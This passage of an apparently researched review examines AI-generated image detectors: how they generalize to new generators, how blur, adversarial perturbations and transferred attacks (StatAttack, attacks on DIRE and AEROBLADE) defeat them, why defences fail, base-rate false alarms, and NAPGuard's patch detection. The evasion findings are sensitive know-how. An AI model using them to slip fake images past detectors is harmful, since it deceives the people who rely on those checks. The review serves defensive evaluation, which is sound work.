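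Changing the threshold would not have fixed the published versions, because they also did poorly at ranking generated images above real ones. Some of the failure may come from the JPEG step rather than the new generators, if a detector had learned to associate compression with real photographs. Even after retraining, the most accurate detector flagged one real image in ten as generated.

MAFDNet's overall accuracy fell from 88.5% to 69.8% on DailyBench and 68.3% on Treasure-37, two outside collections that share some generators with its training data. On Treasure-37 it still caught 84.0% of the generated images, but it also flagged 47.4% of the real ones. Its accuracy was 74.0% for FLUX.1 and 81.6% for Qwen-Image-2512, both missing from the training data, and both figures were higher than its DailyBench average. Unfamiliar generators therefore can't account for the whole drop. A change in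 the real images, or in how they were collected and processed, can reduce accuracy as much.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares older and newer generators at a fixed threshold. These are accuracies for three detectors used as published and for FOX, which the researchers trained on images from none of these generators:

| Generator | DeFake | RINE | B-Free | FOX |
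|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80.5% | 81.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Midjourney v5 | 75.2% | 68.6% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 85.7% | 38.7% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 72.5% | 45.0% | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.3% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Z-Image | 80.1% | 41.1% | 75.6% | 83.4% |

B-Free and FOX are nearly perfect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but at best slightly better than DeFake on the last three generators. High averages in new papers can therefore come from testing on images from older generators. *GenShield* (2026), for example, reports a mean accuracy of 94.93%, but its benchmark includes the early GANs ProGAN and CycleGAN and the early diffusion model Glide.

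Ding and colleagues did not test detectors based on reconstruction error, but *Fragile Reconstruction* did. In its tests, DIRE was nearly perfect on images from the generator it was trained on and much worse on images from unfamiliar generators such as FLUX. AEROBLADE needs no training, and its accuracy varied less between generators.

### Attacks on these detectors

Ordinary image processing can hide the signs that an image was generated. A moderate Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of one pixel, cut MAFDNet's accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and doubling the blur cut it to nearly 50%. Blurring removes the fine detail the detector relies on.

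Hou and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid among the evidence that small, deliberate perturbations can get fake images past detectors. StatAttack, the attack Hou's group developed, adjusts brightness, blur and noise so that fake faces match real ones in the detector's features, which is close to what SIA does to a classifier's features. With full access to the detectors, StatAttack succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases against four that examine pixels.

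StatAttack's images also transferred well between those four. When Hou and colleagues altered ProGAN faces to fool a detector built on ResNet, 73% of them also fooled one built on EfficientNet, compared with 13% of PGD's images. Images made against the ResNet detector fooled two detectors that examine frequencies only 11% to 26% of the time, so detectors that use different evidence seem to share fewer weaknesses.

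*Fragile Reconstruction* reports attacks on DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE using images from four diffusion models, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each model. The attacker had full access and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for every pairing of detector and diffusion model. This is far below guessing because the attack altered both kinds of image, so the detectors passed the generated ones and flagged the real ones. Random noise of the same size did much less harm, leaving DIRE about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75% accurate on FLUX images.

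The researchers explain the collapse by how small reconstruction errors are to begin with. If $x'$ is the attacked image, they measure the relative change in the detector's features:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

For DIRE, this ratio averages about 0.9, so a perturbation that is faint in the photograph makes a change nearly as large as the original values in the error map that DIRE relies on.

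Attackers also reduced the accuracy of detectors they had no access to. Images made against one detector lowered the accuracy of another, trained on a different generator, to about 50%. This figure doesn't show how many generated images evaded detection, because the second detector was usually putting every image in one class. Its accuracy would be 50% whether it called every image real and missed every attack, or called every image generated and raised a false alarm on every photograph.

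A version of DIRE trained on images from the diffusion model ADM classified all pure random noise as generated, while AEROBLADE classified all of it as real. AEROBLADE may therefore be easier to evade with a transferred attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attacks on such detectors transfer between the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of these autoencoders the defender uses.

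*Fragile Reconstruction* tested two standard defences, and both worked poorly. Purifying an image with a diffusion model usually left accuracy near 50%. It also removed the traces that the detectors need, so accuracy on unattacked images fell to 63% for DIRE, 51% for LaRE² and 54% for AEROBLADE. Training on attacked examples left DIRE with 0% to 3.4% accuracy under attack, while LaRE² reached 90% on FLUX and 23% to 39% on the other three generators. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DIRE, because following gradients through its diffusion model took too much computation during training. *Fragile Reconstruction* perturbed DIRE's error maps directly instead, and such changes may not resemble those that a real attack produces.

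How much these results matter depends on how much of the detector an attacker can see. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) argues that white-box attacks are largely unrealistic, since deployed systems rarely reveal their internals, and treats transferred attacks as the realistic threat. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) claims robustness only to transferred attacks, reconstruction and ordinary image degradation. But attackers can see the internals of a detector whose weights are public, and many of the detectors above come with public code or weights.

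### Hiding the generator without revealing the attack

If an attacker adds noise to hide a generator's traces, a perturbation detector may find the noise. A defender can therefore run both kinds of detector and flag any image that either one catches. The detector of generated images may catch a synthetic image with no added noise, and the perturbation detector may catch a noisy one.

Whether this creates a dilemma for the attacker depends on the size of the noise. Changes of 8/255 are twice as large as those that SPAD and Perturbation Forgery detected well, but the attacker may not need changes that large. With a limit of 1/255, AEROBLADE's accuracy under attack was already down to about 20%, and DIRE collapsed almost at once. USAD missed most PGD batches with changes that small. Those batches targeted a classifier, not a detector of generated images, so the comparison only suggests that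 noise could be strong enough to hide an image's origin but too weak to trigger a detector of adversarial images.

Blur, like noise, can hide the signs that a generator made an image. It removes detail, whereas Perturbation Forgery trains its detector on noise added to fine detail. An attacker who knows both detectors could also search for an image that passes both.

*Fragile Reconstruction* did not run a perturbation detector on its attacked images, which would have tested the bind directly. The 2025 benchmark ran both kinds of detector on the same five generative attacks, but it reports their results separately, and none of those attacks tried to hide a generator. DIRE and Perturbation Forgery had almost the same AUROC on Diff-PGD, but this doesn't show whether they missed the same images. Combining them could do much better than either alone if they missed different images, but would add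 little except false alarms if they missed the same ones.

### Most generated images are not attacks

Even a detector that nobody attacks has a problem with harmless generated images. As an illustration, imagine a service that receives a million uploads. One fifth of them are harmless pictures that people made with a generator, and 100 are generated attacks. The detector flags 95% of generated images, harmless or not, and 1% of photographs:

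| Uploads | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 799,900 | 7,999 |
| Harmless generated images | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 198,094 |

About one in 2,100 flagged images is an attack. Even a detector that flagged every generated image and no photographs would only raise this to one in 2,001. With MAFDNet's error rates on the AIGI-26 test set, it would be about one in 2,900.

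Most of the false alarms come from harmless generated images. If the same service received only photographs and the 100 attacks, about one flag in 106 would be an attack. A detector of generated images is therefore more useful for checking passport photographs, where nobody has a good reason to submit a generated image, than on a site where people share pictures of every kind.

A second test can reduce the share of flagged images that are false alarms. Suppose the service also compares the classifier's label with the label from another classifier, and this comparison flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of all other images. On its own, the comparison would flag about 223 images for every attack it caught. If the service reviews only the images that both tests flag, and the tests make their mistakes independently, about one in 47 is an attack. The service then catches about 85 of the 100 attacks,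 compared with 95 for the detector alone.

Sending an image to reviewers only when both detectors flag it reduces their work, but an attacker then needs to fool only one detector. The attacker would have to fool both if a flag from either were enough, but that rule brings back nearly all the false alarms.

### Printed patches and NAPGuard

Some generated attacks occupy only part of a picture, such as a patch printed on a shirt that makes an object-recognition system fail to detect the wearer. Early patches had garish patterns that people noticed easily. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* proposed making patches with a pretrained GAN, such as BigGAN or StyleGAN, so that they look like ordinary pictures. A detector that judges whole images may well miss such a patch, because most of the image is a real photograph and printing may blur the traces the generator leaves.

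Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, trained a detector to find the patches themselves, somewhat as Hu and Pang proposed training on GAN images. They built a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 patches from published attacks, 15 of them naturalistic. They then retrained YOLOv5, a common object-recognition network, to draw a box around any patch.

NAPGuard is based on the idea that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its high frequencies. At those frequencies, a naturalistic patch resembles its surroundings more than a garish one does. NAPGuard is therefore also trained on a sharpened copy of each image, in which the patch and its surroundings look more alike, and learns to compute similar features for the original and the copy. Before checking a new image, it blurs regions with strong low-frequency content so that the natural-looking part of the patch interferes less with detection.

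The results are average precisions, which combine how many patches a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. GNAP patches come from a GAN and DM-NAP patches from a diffusion model. LAP is a third naturalistic attack:

| Detector | GNAP | DM-NAP | LAP | Average, naturalistic | Average, other patches |
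|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | 34.0 | 40.5 | 17.7 | 30.8 | 53.1 |
| Retrained YOLOv5 | 68.0 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 52.9 | 71.8 |
| NAPGuard | 88.3 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 90.3 |

Natural appearance made detection harder for the two simpler detectors but not for NAPGuard. The 60.24-point improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the gain over Ad-YOLO, an earlier patch detector. The gain over YOLOv5 retrained on the same data is 38.10 points, which better isolates the effect of the new method. Nearly all of that 38.10-point gain comes from the sharpened copies, since the blurring step alone added only 1.14 points.

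NAPGuard did much worse in an outside test on other scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports an average precision of 99.5 on INRIA, a collection of photographs of people that NAPGuard was trained on, but 43 to 58 on four other collections. NAPGuard often drew boxes too small or missed the patch, especially when the patch was small in the picture. The paper doesn't describe these patches as naturalistic, so the drop reflects the new scenes and patch sizes more than natural appearance.

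Wu and colleagues leave tests in real-world scenes to future work. A useful control in those tests would be ordinary shirts printed with pictures from the same GANs. NAPGuard's scores come from a dataset built around adversarial patches, and they don't measure how often it would flag a harmless picture of a dog on someone's shirt.
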